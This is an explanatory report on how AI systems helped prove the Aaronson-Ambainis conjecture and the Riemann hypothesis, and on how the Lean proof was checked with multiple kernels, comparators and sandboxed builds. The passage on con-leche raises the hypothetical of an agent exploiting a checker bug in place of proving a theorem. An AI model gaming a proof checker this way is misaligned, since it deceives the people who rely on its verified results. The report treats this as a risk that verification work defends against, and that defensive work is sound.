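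That much is easy to arrange, but the proof also prescribes certain bits of each string that must flip, and the easy construction doesn't respect this. The proof therefore considers all permutations at once by means of a determinant, which adds up one term for each permutation, some with a plus sign and some with a minus. A term contains a factor a for each time the first bit fails to flip, a factor b for the second bit, and so on. In the example, the determinant is

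ab(1 − a²)(1 − b²).

Its lowest term, ab, stands for one failure of each bit. The proof shows that the lowest terms always stay within the limits, and that deleting every permutation that breaks the prescriptions doesn't change them. Some permutation must therefore meet both requirements, although the proof doesn't identify it.

The proof makes the link to certificates by taking a yes string whose exact opposite is a no string. Each bit that fails to flip is one where the new yes string differs from that no string. If the certificates spread their weight thinly, strings with different answers must differ in many bits, so many bits fail to flip, and the influences must be large enough to allow for these failures. The same argument, applied to smaller sets of bits, covers every pair of a yes string and a no string.

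### What the people and the model did

David Turturean of PSI chose the problem, built the research system and ran it. The system coordinated many copies of a non-public Anthropic model. Some searched the literature, while others proposed ideas, combined and tested them, or supervised the rest. Turturean states that AI models produced the mathematical statements in the paper. A copy of the model wrote the first draft, which he reviewed and edited.

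According to the paper's timeline, the copies began with a lemma that David Reimer had used to prove a conjecture in probability, and a related inequality by Jeff Kahn, Michael Saks and Clifford Smyth. The copies set out to find a version for fractional certificates. They proposed the inequality above early on, and the statement about permutations that underlies it only later. On the third day they wrote a complete proof, with C = 22. PSI then asked the system to work on related open problems, and while doing so it lowered C to 11 and then to 7.

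Aaronson had known about the proof for several weeks before the announcement and had to keep it secret, so the run took place some time earlier. According to PSI, people supplied the problem and the system but none of the argument. That is less human guidance than in August, when Jarred Sumner pressed Claude for new directions, or in September, when OpenAI's staff passed ideas between groups of agents. However, neither the disclosure nor the timeline in the paper quotes the prompts. Aaronson doesn't know how much PSI's system added to what the model could do alone. He was surprised that the conjecture hadn't been among OpenAI's October results, because he assumed OpenAI had tried it.

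### How experts came to understand it

People had reason to be careful with a proof of this conjecture. Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein had announced one in *Quantum speedups need structure* (2019), and Aaronson had written about it on his blog. Aaronson reports in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that they retracted it after Paata Ivanisvili found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma.

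This time there was a formal proof, and Lean's kernel had accepted it. Aaronson hadn't yet understood the argument when he wrote his post on 8 November, but he said he believed it because of the Lean certificate and because human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

Those experts were Guy Blanc of MIT and Li-Yang Tan, Carmen Strassle and Jordan Docter of Stanford. In August they had proved the prediction about quantum computers in a special case, for algorithms that read their input in a fixed number of parallel rounds. Aaronson put them in touch with PSI, which shared the proof with them before the announcement. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) quotes their verdict that "everything is brought together in a rather magical way".

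Blanc and colleagues had put their own exposition online by the time of Aaronson's post. In it, they prove a weaker bound so that the argument is simpler, and explain how each step relates to earlier work. They used Anthropic's public models in preparing it. Mathematicians could therefore study the idea within days. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came out two weeks later, had no readable version at release.

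Three computer scientists at Stony Brook University had spent four months on the conjecture with ChatGPT, using a different approach, but lacked an inequality like Turturean's. Four days after the announcement, they had used the idea to complete a proof only a few pages long, *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder, 2026). The paper includes its own proof of the one special case of the inequality that it needs. Huffstutler and colleagues showed that, for yes-or-no questions with a definite answer on a fixed fraction of strings, the number of ordinary reads grows at most like the sixth power of the number of quantum reads.

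## How the Riemann hypothesis was proved

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Riemann had called the statement "sehr wahrscheinlich" (very likely) in 1859. He did not pursue a proof because his memoir didn't need one, as Claude recounted in the August paper on the zeros.

Alpöge released a 17-million-line formal proof in Lean, but no proof in prose. Claude had written him a prose version of more than 250,000 pages. Its first theorem began with the observation that a real number other than 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2. Alpöge thought it would be wrong to post such "slop", so he published only the code and promised to write the argument up properly once he understood it better.

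### From October to November

Since his student days, Alpöge had secretly planned to work on the hypothesis eventually, and he had tried to learn every tool that might help. His note includes a timeline that Claude compiled. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) traces the timeline's first entry to OpenAI's mass release that day.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
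| 6 October | OpenAI publishes an argument that uses a determinant. Alpöge recognises it as a method of Sergei Stepanov's with one ingredient, multiplicity, missing |
| 9 October | On certain elliptic curves, differentiating p times gives zero modulo p for about half of all primes p |
| From 19 October | A new proof of a theorem related to the Riemann hypothesis, using signs and Fourier analysis |
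| 20 October | Alpöge settles on a particular weighted sum over the primes |
| 16 November | Proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis |

The last step came late on a Sunday night, though Quanta Magazine gives the date as Monday 16 November. Alpöge then sent Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, a message that began "Hypothetically, if I were to have". He held the news back until Friday because of a constraint he doesn't specify. He called the timing "horrible", and Quanta Magazine presumes this was because Anthropic had just sold shares to the public for the first time.

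### What Alpöge and Claude each supplied

Alpöge takes credit for the direction. He was thinking about a simpler setting, where number theorists had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis, and he wanted to combine two quite different ideas that both appear there. He also steered Claude to the corresponding situation for ordinary numbers.

From then on, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me". His main example concerns a chain of operations, called theta lifts, that the argument needed. Claude proposed that for a sum over the primes up to X, the chain should have about √X links, a suggestion Alpöge expects to astonish other mathematicians. Claude also knew the theory of automorphic forms on large groups, which Alpöge says he had neglected out of youthful stubbornness. For the parts where Claude was the expert, Alpöge's timeline paraphrases a machine-written summary that he warns "might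 make zero sense".

Anthropic's session logs show who suggested what for the August result. The division of labour for the November result is less certain, because the evidence is Alpöge's recollection and Claude's timeline, both from within days of the event.

Quanta Magazine contrasts this way of working with OpenAI's single-prompt results of October, which included the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The full hypothesis took an expert weeks of repeated attempts with Claude. It is unclear how much of the expert's guidance was necessary. Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis in August, when Jarred Sumner offered little more than encouragement. But Alpöge may have had a stronger model than Sumner, and he certainly had the determinant from OpenAI's October release, which helped to start the guided work.

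### Stepanov's argument for polynomials

In the toy setting, which mathematicians call the function-field case, polynomials with coefficients modulo a prime p take the place of whole numbers. Like whole numbers, they factor in essentially one way into primes, which here are polynomials that don't factor any further. Curves in this setting have their own zeta functions, whose zeros all have real part 1/2. Helmut Hasse proved this for elliptic curves in the 1930s and André Weil for all curves in the 1940s.

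For an elliptic curve, the theorem bounds the counts that Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer used. The number of solutions modulo p differs from p by at most 2√p. When p = 5, there must be between one and nine solutions, and y² = x³ − 2 has five. For a prime p near 10,000, the number is within about 200 of p.

Stepanov found a much more elementary proof in 1969. It starts from the fact that a polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counted with multiplicity. If the polynomial has a root of multiplicity M at each of N points, then N is at most D/M.

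Take the points to be the values of x for which x³ − 2 is a nonzero square modulo p. Each of them gives two solutions, one for each square root. Stepanov's method constructs a polynomial with a root of multiplicity M at every one of these points and a degree of at most about

Mp/2 + C(M² + p),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on p. Dividing by M shows that there are at most about p/2 + C(M + p/M) such points. The first term is what one would expect, because about half of all nonzero residues are squares. The second is the error, and it depends on the choice of M. For p near 10,000:

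- If M = 1, the error is about 10,000C, which makes the bound useless.
- If M = 10, it is 1,010C.
- If M = 100, it is 200C.
- If M = 1,000, it is back to 1,010C.

The best choice is therefore M ≈ √p, which gives an error of order √p. The same argument applied to the non-squares gives the lower bound.

Such a polynomial exists because of how derivatives behave modulo p. A root of multiplicity M is one where the polynomial and its first M − 1 derivatives all vanish. The derivative of x⁵ is 5x⁴, which is zero modulo 5, so x⁵ behaves like a constant under differentiation. Yet x⁵ and x take the same value modulo 5 at every whole number. For instance, 2⁵ is 32, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Stepanov put powers of xᵖ into his polynomial, which he could treat as constants when he differentiated and replace with powers of x when he substituted a point. This left so few conditions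 on the coefficients that some nonzero polynomial had to satisfy them all.

In October, Alpöge worked with a different proof of the same theorem, which he considers new. Give x a weight of 1 if x³ − 2 is a nonzero square modulo p, −1 if it isn't a square and 0 if it is zero. The sum of the weights, S, is the number of solutions minus p. For p = 5 the weights are −1, 1, 1, 0 and −1, which add up to 0. Adding up products of k weights in two different orders gives

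pN = Sᵏ + R,

where N is the total over only those choices of x that satisfy a certain quadratic equation, and R is a remainder that is easy to bound. The large parts of pN and Sᵏ have opposite signs, so they can't cancel each other, and neither can be much larger than R. Taking the k-th root then shows that S is at most roughly √p. Alpöge writes that the Fourier analysis in this proof led him and Claude to try chains of theta lifts.

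### A substitute for multiplicity

None of this carries over directly, because whole numbers have no useful derivative. If a derivative of whole numbers obeyed the usual rules, it would be zero for every number. Since 1 = 1 × 1, the product rule makes the derivative of 1 equal to twice itself, so it is 0. Every other whole number is a sum of 1s, so the sum rule makes its derivative 0 too. A derivative that is always zero can't be used to distinguish a multiple root from a simple one.

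The nearest thing to a multiple root among whole numbers is divisibility by a power of a prime, and the nearest thing to degree is size. Pafnuty Chebyshev combined the two in the 1850s. The number of ways to choose 10 things from 20 is

184,756 = 4 × 11 × 13 × 17 × 19.

The number of ways to choose 10 things from 20 is divisible by every prime between 10 and 20, so it is at least as large as their product. It is also less than 2²⁰, the number of ways to choose any number of things from 20. The same argument shows that the product of the primes between n and 2n is less than 4ⁿ. This gives only an upper bound on the primes, since a large number needn't have many prime factors.

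The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has the same basic shape, but it needs numbers that are divisible by much higher powers of primes, and theta functions supply them. The simplest theta function is

θ(t) = 1 + 2e^(−πt) + 2e^(−4πt) + 2e^(−9πt) + …,

with the squares in the exponents. It has a hidden symmetry, θ(1/t) = √t × θ(t). For example, θ(4) is about 1.000007, and θ(1/4) is twice that, about 2.000014. The lecture notes *Riemann and zeta* describe this symmetry as a key to extending the zeta function to the whole plane.

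Unlike whole numbers, theta functions have derivatives. The useful ones belong to elliptic curves with extra symmetries, such as y² = x³ − x, where replacing x with −x and y with iy leaves the equation true. For this curve, the primes that matter are 3, 7, 11 and the others that don't factor in the Gaussian integers. If p is one of them, differentiating p times gives zero modulo p. That is the entry for 9 October in the timeline, and it takes over the role of xᵖ in Stepanov's argument. As a result, the a-th derivative of the theta function at a suitable point, after scaling, is divisible by roughly

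p^(a/p + a/p³ + a/p⁵ + …).

If a is 100 and p is 3, the exponent is about 37, minus a correction that grows like log a. Taking logarithms and summing over all such primes gives a weighted count of them, so a limit on the size of the derivative also limits this count.

By itself this corresponds to multiplicity one, which was useless in Stepanov's argument. Theta lifts raise the multiplicity. A theta lift turns one automorphic form, a function with a large group of symmetries, into another. It multiplies the first form by a theta function of two sets of variables and averages over the first set, which leaves a form in the second set. In a finite version, the theta function would be a table of numbers and the first form a list with one entry for each row. Multiplying each row by its entry and then adding up each column would give the new list.

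Each lift makes the values divisible by about the same additional power of each prime, so after m lifts the exponents are about m times as large. Alpöge and Claude first saw this for multiplicity two. After that, Alpöge was confident that more lifts would give higher multiplicity, although he was by now working outside his expertise.

### Two estimates of one volume

*On a complete written proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) gives a fuller account of the end of the chain. Baiying Liu follows a shorter arrangement of the proof by Luke Sernau, who worked with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic. For primes up to x, the number of lifts m is the smallest power of 2 that is at least √x. If x were 100, there would be 16 lifts. The first form would be defined on the symmetries of a space with 3²¹, or about 10 billion, dimensions, and each lift would add five times that many. The actual argument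 starts at a much larger x, because some of Liu's estimates need an x with more than 6,000 digits.

The final step compares a lower and an upper bound on the same volume. For example, in two dimensions, the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 3) span a parallelogram with an area of 5. Vectors with whole-number coordinates always give a whole-number area, so the area is at least 1 unless the vectors lie on one line. The area is also at most the product of the vectors' lengths, here about 7.1. Both bounds extend to any number of dimensions.

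In the proof, the lifted forms are the vectors. Their coordinates are divisible by high powers of primes, and dividing by these powers shortens the vectors while keeping the coordinates generalised whole numbers. If there were too many primes, the vectors would become too short to span a volume that large.

Let E be the amount by which a weighted sum over the primes exceeds its expected value. Leaving out some scaling, and taking the logarithm of the volume per dimension, Liu shows that

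A − errors ≤ volume ≤ A − mE + errors,

where A is a large known quantity. It appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves mE smaller than the errors combined. Since m is at least √x, E is at most about 1/√x times the errors, and one can make these grow as slowly as any chosen small power of x.

This also explains why Alpöge asked about Claude's √X, "what else could it be?" A shorter chain would give too weak a bound. A much longer one with equally small errors would give a false bound, because even zeros on the critical line cause fluctuations of about 1/√x.

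The upper estimate is the easier of the two. The generalised whole numbers, like those in the unit distance construction, can be as close to zero as one likes. Only the product of such a number with its companions is an ordinary whole number: √2 − 1 is about 0.41, but multiplying it by −√2 − 1 gives −1. Liu therefore has to control the volume together with all its companions, and to show that it isn't zero. The page counts of the text give an idea of where the work is:

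| Part | Pages | Task |
|---|---|---|
| I | 41 | Choose the number systems and the forms, and relate them to the sum over primes |
| II | 118 | Show that the lifted forms span almost the whole space |
| III | 85 | Bound the volume from above |
| IV | 87 | Prove facts about Galois representations, which describe symmetries among the roots of equations |
| V | 191 | Use them to bound the volume from below |
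| VI | 4 | Deduce the Riemann hypothesis |
| Appendices | 49 | Supply local calculations for Part IV |

### From one inequality to the hypothesis

The last part takes only four pages because the rest of the proof involves the zeta function in only one place. Rubinstein isolates that place in a working guide he wrote with Claude, Codex and Gemini. He deduces the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality (M), an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers.

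A simpler sum, which appears in Alpöge's timeline, shows how this works. Each power n of a prime p, up to x, contributes

log p × (1/n − 1/x).

The total should be close to log x − 1.577. For x = 10, the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. Their contributions add up to 0.911, and the estimate is 0.725, so the excess is 0.186. The Riemann hypothesis follows if, for every positive δ, the excess is below x^(−1/2 + δ) once x is large enough.

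Each zero adds a wave to the excess, as it does to the count of primes, but here a zero with real part a adds a wave of size x^(a − 1). If a is more than 1/2, the wave is too large to stay under the bound. No lower bound is needed, because waves average out to zero. Their sum can stay under a bound smaller than the waves only if a steady negative term of at least the same size as the waves offsets the upward swings. Edmund Landau made this idea precise in 1905. Such a steady term would have to come from a zero on the real axis, and the zeta function has none between 0 and 1.

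This is fortunate, because comparing the two volumes gives only an upper bound for the primes, just as Chebyshev's argument did.

The actual proof uses a more selective sum. In the version for the zeta function, Liu keeps only the prime powers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 18,480. He also chooses an auxiliary prime d, which gives about half of the remaining primes a weight of 0 and the other half a weight of 2. This makes the sum match the primes that divide the theta values, but it also brings in the zeros of other functions, with the opposite sign. A zero of one of those functions could hide a misplaced zero of the zeta function. To prevent this, Liu supposes that a misplaced zero exists and draws a small rectangle around it. He then shows that some choice of d leaves the other functions without zeros in that rectangle, so the inequality rules out the misplaced zero.

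The other functions are Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function with repeating coefficients. One of them is

1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …,

which describes how evenly the primes are split between those that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 and those that leave 3. Below 100 there are 11 of the first kind and 13 of the second. The generalized Riemann hypothesis states that the non-trivial zeros of all these functions have real part 1/2 too, and it keeps such differences down to around √x.

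Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalized hypothesis. In Liu's text, this requires little more than replacing 18,480 with a multiple that fits the L-function. Many theorems that assumed the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions no longer need the assumption. One is that the fast test for prime numbers Gary Miller published in 1976 never gives a wrong answer. Alpöge expects the method to extend to the zeta functions of larger number systems but has not yet done this.

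### What exists in writing

Rubinstein had a 164-page guide ready the day after the announcement and a 265-page version the day after that. The guide proves that the Riemann hypothesis follows from (M), using two estimates for Dirichlet characters that he derives from published theorems. It reduces (M) to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, but proves none of them outright and so doesn't prove (M). It works out only one case in full, that of the lemniscate, a figure-eight curve whose arc length leads to the elliptic curve y² = x³ − x. On 22 November, the core of the argument therefore still existed only in Lean code and in Claude's 250,000 unpublished pages.

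Liu's text, about 600 pages long, followed on 27 November. He presents it as a complete proof that relies on published mathematics and not on the Lean files. He had help from Codex and Claude with drafting, reasoning and checking. If the text is correct, every step in Rubinstein's list now has a written proof. However, Lean has checked Sernau's code but not Liu's prose, and mathematicians have had little more than a week to read Liu's text.

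The text is not easy to read, even for specialists. The notation alone takes about seven pages, and some letters have several meanings. For instance, B is a logarithm in some places and an operator in others. The argument also draws on an unusual range of subjects. In an online chat quoted by Quanta Magazine, Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist at Jean Monnet University in France, wrote that "it basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years".

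Mathematicians had hoped a proof would do more than confirm the hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that in March Terence Tao expected a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Liu's outline looks more like a new connection. Theta lifts and Stepanov's method were both decades old, and the new step was to use one in the other's role. Williams wrote on 24 November that the proof was still too long and rough for anyone to tell whether its ideas would help elsewhere.

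Experts have begun to explain the proof to each other. Jack Thorne spoke about it at Cambridge on 1 December, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into the main lecture theatre to hear him.

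## How the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was checked

In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared the proof correct on 21 November, the day after Alpöge released it and six days before Liu's written version appeared. They gave their reasons as answers to four questions that Kevin Buzzard had posted on 12 November on the blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He recommends asking them about any Lean proof, particularly one that AI has written:

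1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a fault in the checker?

Terence Tao had listed similar tests in August in *Palomar* (2026), which announced a registry of Lean-verified mathematics. Software can do most of the work of answering the last three questions, but a person has to answer the first.

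### The formal statement

To show how easily a formal statement goes wrong, Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement, but nobody could prove it. A statement that is true but weaker than the conjecture is a more dangerous mistake, because a correct proof of it will pass every later test. Buzzard notes that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

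Alpöge's first theorem uses a definition that was already in Mathlib. It has six parts, in this order:

- `def RiemannHypothesis : Prop` gives a name to a proposition without asserting that it is true.
- `∀ (s : ℂ)` means "for every complex number s".
- `(_ : riemannZeta s = 0)` adds the condition that s is a zero of the zeta function. The underscore means that the condition doesn't need a name.
- `(_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))` requires that no natural number n makes s equal to −2(n + 1). Since n starts at 0, this excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on, the trivial zeros.
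- `(_ : s ≠ 1)` excludes the one point where the zeta function has no value.
- `s.re = 1 / 2` is the conclusion, that the real part of s is one half. Dividing 1 by 2 as natural numbers would give 0 in Lean, but the real part is a real number, so this is an ordinary half.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* retells how the condition s ≠ 1 was added. David Loeffler's first formal statement lacked it, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. A function in Lean has a value at every point, so Mathlib's zeta function has one at 1, where the usual zeta function is undefined. If that arbitrary value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would have been false just because of that choice. The value is about −0.977, so the condition makes no difference, and Lean can prove the two versions equivalent.

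A reader also has to trust that `riemannZeta` is the zeta function. Mathlib contains proofs that it equals the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of s is above 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the definition and the formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have tailored either one to the proof.

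The release has four more theorems. One restates the Riemann hypothesis, and three concern Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge's code supplies the statements of these three, so they had received less scrutiny than Mathlib's. Two of them cover only zeros with a real part strictly between 0 and 1. A statement that also allowed a real part of 0 would be false, because one of the L-functions is the zeta function without its factor for the prime 2, or (1 − 1/2ˢ) × ζ(s). This function is zero wherever 2ˢ = 1, for instance at about 9.06i, and these zeros have real part 0. They were never part of the generalized hypothesis.

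### Compiling 17 million lines

When Lean compiles a file, it turns the source into elementary steps and passes them to the kernel. Alpöge's proof has 175,187 files, called modules, and is about seven times the size of Mathlib. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that compiling the modules took 21 hours on a powerful Amazon server.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his own machine ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He told the company he couldn't vouch for anything until he saw the code compile, so Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He ran the code in a sandbox, cut off from the rest of the machine, because compiling a Lean file can run programs contained in it, and AI-written code could in theory delete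 files.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to check the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the day of its release, and it compiled without errors. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) contains his results. Rubinstein also compiled it without errors, on servers at the University of Waterloo. By the next day, dozens of people had reported success.

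To rule out gaps marked `sorry`, both mathematicians had Lean list the axioms behind the five theorems. It listed only the three standard ones:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when mathematicians group equivalent objects together, as they do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, the members of a group become equal.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from any collection that isn't empty, even without a rule for picking it.

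Most of Mathlib relies on these too. Sutherland also confirmed that Alpöge's code declares no axioms of its own.

### What a comparator does

The last line of the proof, `riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis`, could still be misleading. If someone had redefined a symbol somewhere in the 175,187 files, the line could look like Mathlib's statement but mean something trivial. No human could rule this out by reading the files.

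A comparator mechanically checks that the complete proof proves the intended statements. It compares the proof with a file called the challenge, which imports only Mathlib and contains the five statements with `sorry` in place of their proofs. The challenge is short enough for people to read in full. The comparator works with both in their elementary form, without abbreviations or notation, and checks that each of the five theorems has the same statement in both. It also compares the definitions used in those statements, the definitions those use, and so on. If the proof contained an altered zeta function, the comparison would fail at that definition. The comparator then checks the axioms and has one or more kernels check the proof.

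The Lean and Mathlib communities used two such tools, Lean's own `comparator` and an independently written mode of the proof checker con-leche. When Sutherland last updated his page, at 22:05 UTC on 20 November, con-leche had matched all five theorems, and `comparator` had matched the statements but was still running its kernels. The next day, the communities reported that both tools had confirmed the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland had also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them byte-for-byte identical.

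### Faults in the checkers

The fourth question was a serious one in 2026. The Collatz conjecture says that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that contained no `sorry` and was accepted by Lean.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains the mistake in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The kernel skipped part of its check for one complicated kind of definition. Someone could put a meaningless expression in the unchecked part and use it to prove anything, including a contradiction. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of receiving a detailed report.

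The usual safeguard against such bugs is to check the file with a second kernel, but Kumar's file had also passed nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, cited this in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed, and he compared using a second checker to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either.

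De Moura's account weakens the objection. Kumar had used a week-old copy of nanoda with an unrelated bug that had since been fixed, and the false proof needed both bugs to pass. Independent kernels therefore do protect against false proofs, but only if people keep them up to date, and each additional kernel makes such a coincidence less likely.

Bugs outside the kernel are another risk. Marc Ilunga of the security company Trail of Bits describes one in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). A bug in the function that extracts parts of a text string let Ilunga write a few nonsensical lines that Lean displayed as a checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The bug affected stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version Alpöge's proof uses.

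For this reason the decisive checks used an export, a file that lists every definition and every step of every proof but contains no program for a checker to run. It takes up 61.6 gigabytes when unpacked. Even if malicious code had interfered with Lean while it compiled the proof, it couldn't interfere with a separate program reading this file. Sutherland recorded these results on 20 November:

| Check | Result | Finished (UTC) |
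|---|---|---|
| Compile all modules | No errors | 16:43 |
| Pass every compiled module through Lean's kernel again | All 175,187 accepted | About 18:17 |
| nanoda, on the export | Accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads | 19:05 |
| con-leche, on the export | Accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads | 21:19 |
| lean4lean, on each compiled module | All 175,187 accepted | About 21:55 |

Compiling takes hours, and much of that time goes into searching for proofs of small facts. Checking the export takes minutes because the export already contains those proofs.

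Five modules exceeded lean4lean's default step limit but passed when Sutherland raised it. The copies of con-leche and its sister program con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they didn't support one type of definition in it. A newer version of con-leche supported that type, and the communities' statement the next day lists both programs among those that accepted the proof.

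Rubinstein finished his own checks on 21 November with the same outcome. He counted 1,484,729 declarations in nanoda, compared with 1,468,418 in Sutherland's run of con-leche. A declaration is a single definition, theorem or axiom. The two programs presumably count some of them differently.

### A checker with its own proof

Con-leche, unlike other kernels, has a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction. Its author, Joachim Breitner, works on Lean at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops it. He recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he kept working on Lean while on leave in July.

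That year, AI models had become very good at finding bugs in kernels, and AI was writing ever longer proofs. Some people wondered whether an agent that couldn't prove a theorem might look for a bug and exploit it instead. Breitner has never seen an agent try this without being asked to. But he thought the real remedy was a checker proved correct, and Mario Carneiro's project to prove lean4lean correct had been running for years and was still unfinished.

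On 30 July he asked Claude for something less ambitious, a checker that would justify each step in set theory as it ran. Within a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow to be practical. Con-leche avoids this bookkeeping because its proof covers the checking program once and for all. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's "heavy supervision", as de Moura puts it in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026).

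The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In the model, each Lean type becomes a set, and each object of that type becomes a member of the set. Since propositions are types in Lean, a proved proposition becomes a set with at least one member. A contradiction such as 0 = 1 becomes the empty set, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it. The proof also addresses the worry that Lean's logic itself, rather than a program that implements it, might be inconsistent.

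The guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent. It also relies on Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof about con-leche. This makes the reasoning slightly circular, though a kernel bug would matter only if that proof depended on it. A bug in the compiler that turns the program into machine code could also cause errors, even if the program itself is correct.

Con-ron is meant to cover the last of these. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. Rust has a different compiler, and de Moura thinks it very unlikely that both compilers have the same bug.

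### The shortened proof

Volunteers had meanwhile started a project called rh-trim to map the code and make it smaller. Jay reports that only 6.6% of the code was the final argument. The rest built the tools the argument needs, including a good deal of established mathematics that Mathlib lacked. Deleting everything the five theorems didn't use would have shrunk the code by only about 8%, and the reduced version never compiled.

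On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof called *grh-lean*. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, less than half a percent of the original. A second edition of about 300,000 lines has a clearer structure and explanatory notes. An ordinary 12-core computer with 24 gigabytes of memory can build the compact edition in an hour or two if it already has a compiled copy of Mathlib.

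Rubinstein checked the compact edition the next day. All 794 modules compiled, and the five theorems again depended only on the three standard axioms. He then ran Lean's comparator in its "paranoid" mode, which checks a proof with six kernels:

- Lean's official kernel
- a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted
- nanoda
- lean4lean
- con-leche
- con-ron

All six accepted the proof, after five hours. Rubinstein's servers didn't allow the usual sandbox, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same verdict.

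The new proof makes it less likely that the argument passed Lean's checks only because of a software fault. A kernel bug that mattered only in the discarded code can't affect the new proof, which uses Lean 4.35.0, a version that no longer has the bug Ilunga found. But the new proof follows the same mathematical argument, so it isn't independent evidence that the ideas are sound.

The two releases state the theorems in identical files but use different versions of Mathlib. According to Artificial Wasteland, Sutherland found that the main definitions were the same but some lower-level ones differed, and nobody had formally proved the two sets equivalent. This gap is minor because the original proof had already passed with its own version of Mathlib, and anyone can read both sets of definitions.

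### What could still be wrong

The theorem could be false only if the statement doesn't mean what it appears to mean or all the checkers failed. The statement is a few lines long, and number theorists had examined it before anyone had a proof. One checker has a mathematical guarantee, and others were written by different people in different programming languages. They would all have to accept the same false step in both the long proof and the short one. People also repeated the checks on many machines, which rules out a hardware error.

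That leaves the possibility that set theory is inconsistent, which would undermine most of modern mathematics along with this proof. Nobody can prove that set theory is consistent without assuming something at least as strong, but mathematicians have used it for a century without finding a contradiction. The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote that they had "full confidence" in the proof. That is reasonable, because an error is far less likely here than in a long paper that only a few referees have read.

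On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Torres reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added a note saying that several people had found problems in the proof with the help of AI models.

Masullo's readers could at least see what he was trying to do. A kernel checks each step separately, and it accepts a step that contains a new idea the same way it accepts one that adds two numbers. It returns a single verdict for the whole proof, without indicating which of the 1.5 million declarations matter. The original code gave readers little help because only one of its files contained comments. Sernau's rewrite helped more because it also shortened the argument, and Liu worked from that version when he wrote his 600 pages.

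## What counts as AI solving a problem

Lean's check established that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not who or what proved it. People who disagree about whether AI has solved a problem are often applying different tests, and each test can be read loosely or strictly.

| Test | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fame | Specialists in one field know the problem well | Mathematicians in every field know it |
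| Novelty | Nobody has found an earlier solution | The proof also does more than adapt a known argument |
| Correctness | Experts have checked the proof | A proof assistant has accepted a formal proof of the right statement |
| AI's share | The AI supplied at least one idea that the proof depends on | Nobody steered the AI after setting the problem |
| Understanding | Experts can explain the strategy | Experts have followed the whole argument and can rework it |
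| Repeatability | Someone has got the same or a similar model to succeed again | Outsiders can do so with a public model and no hints |

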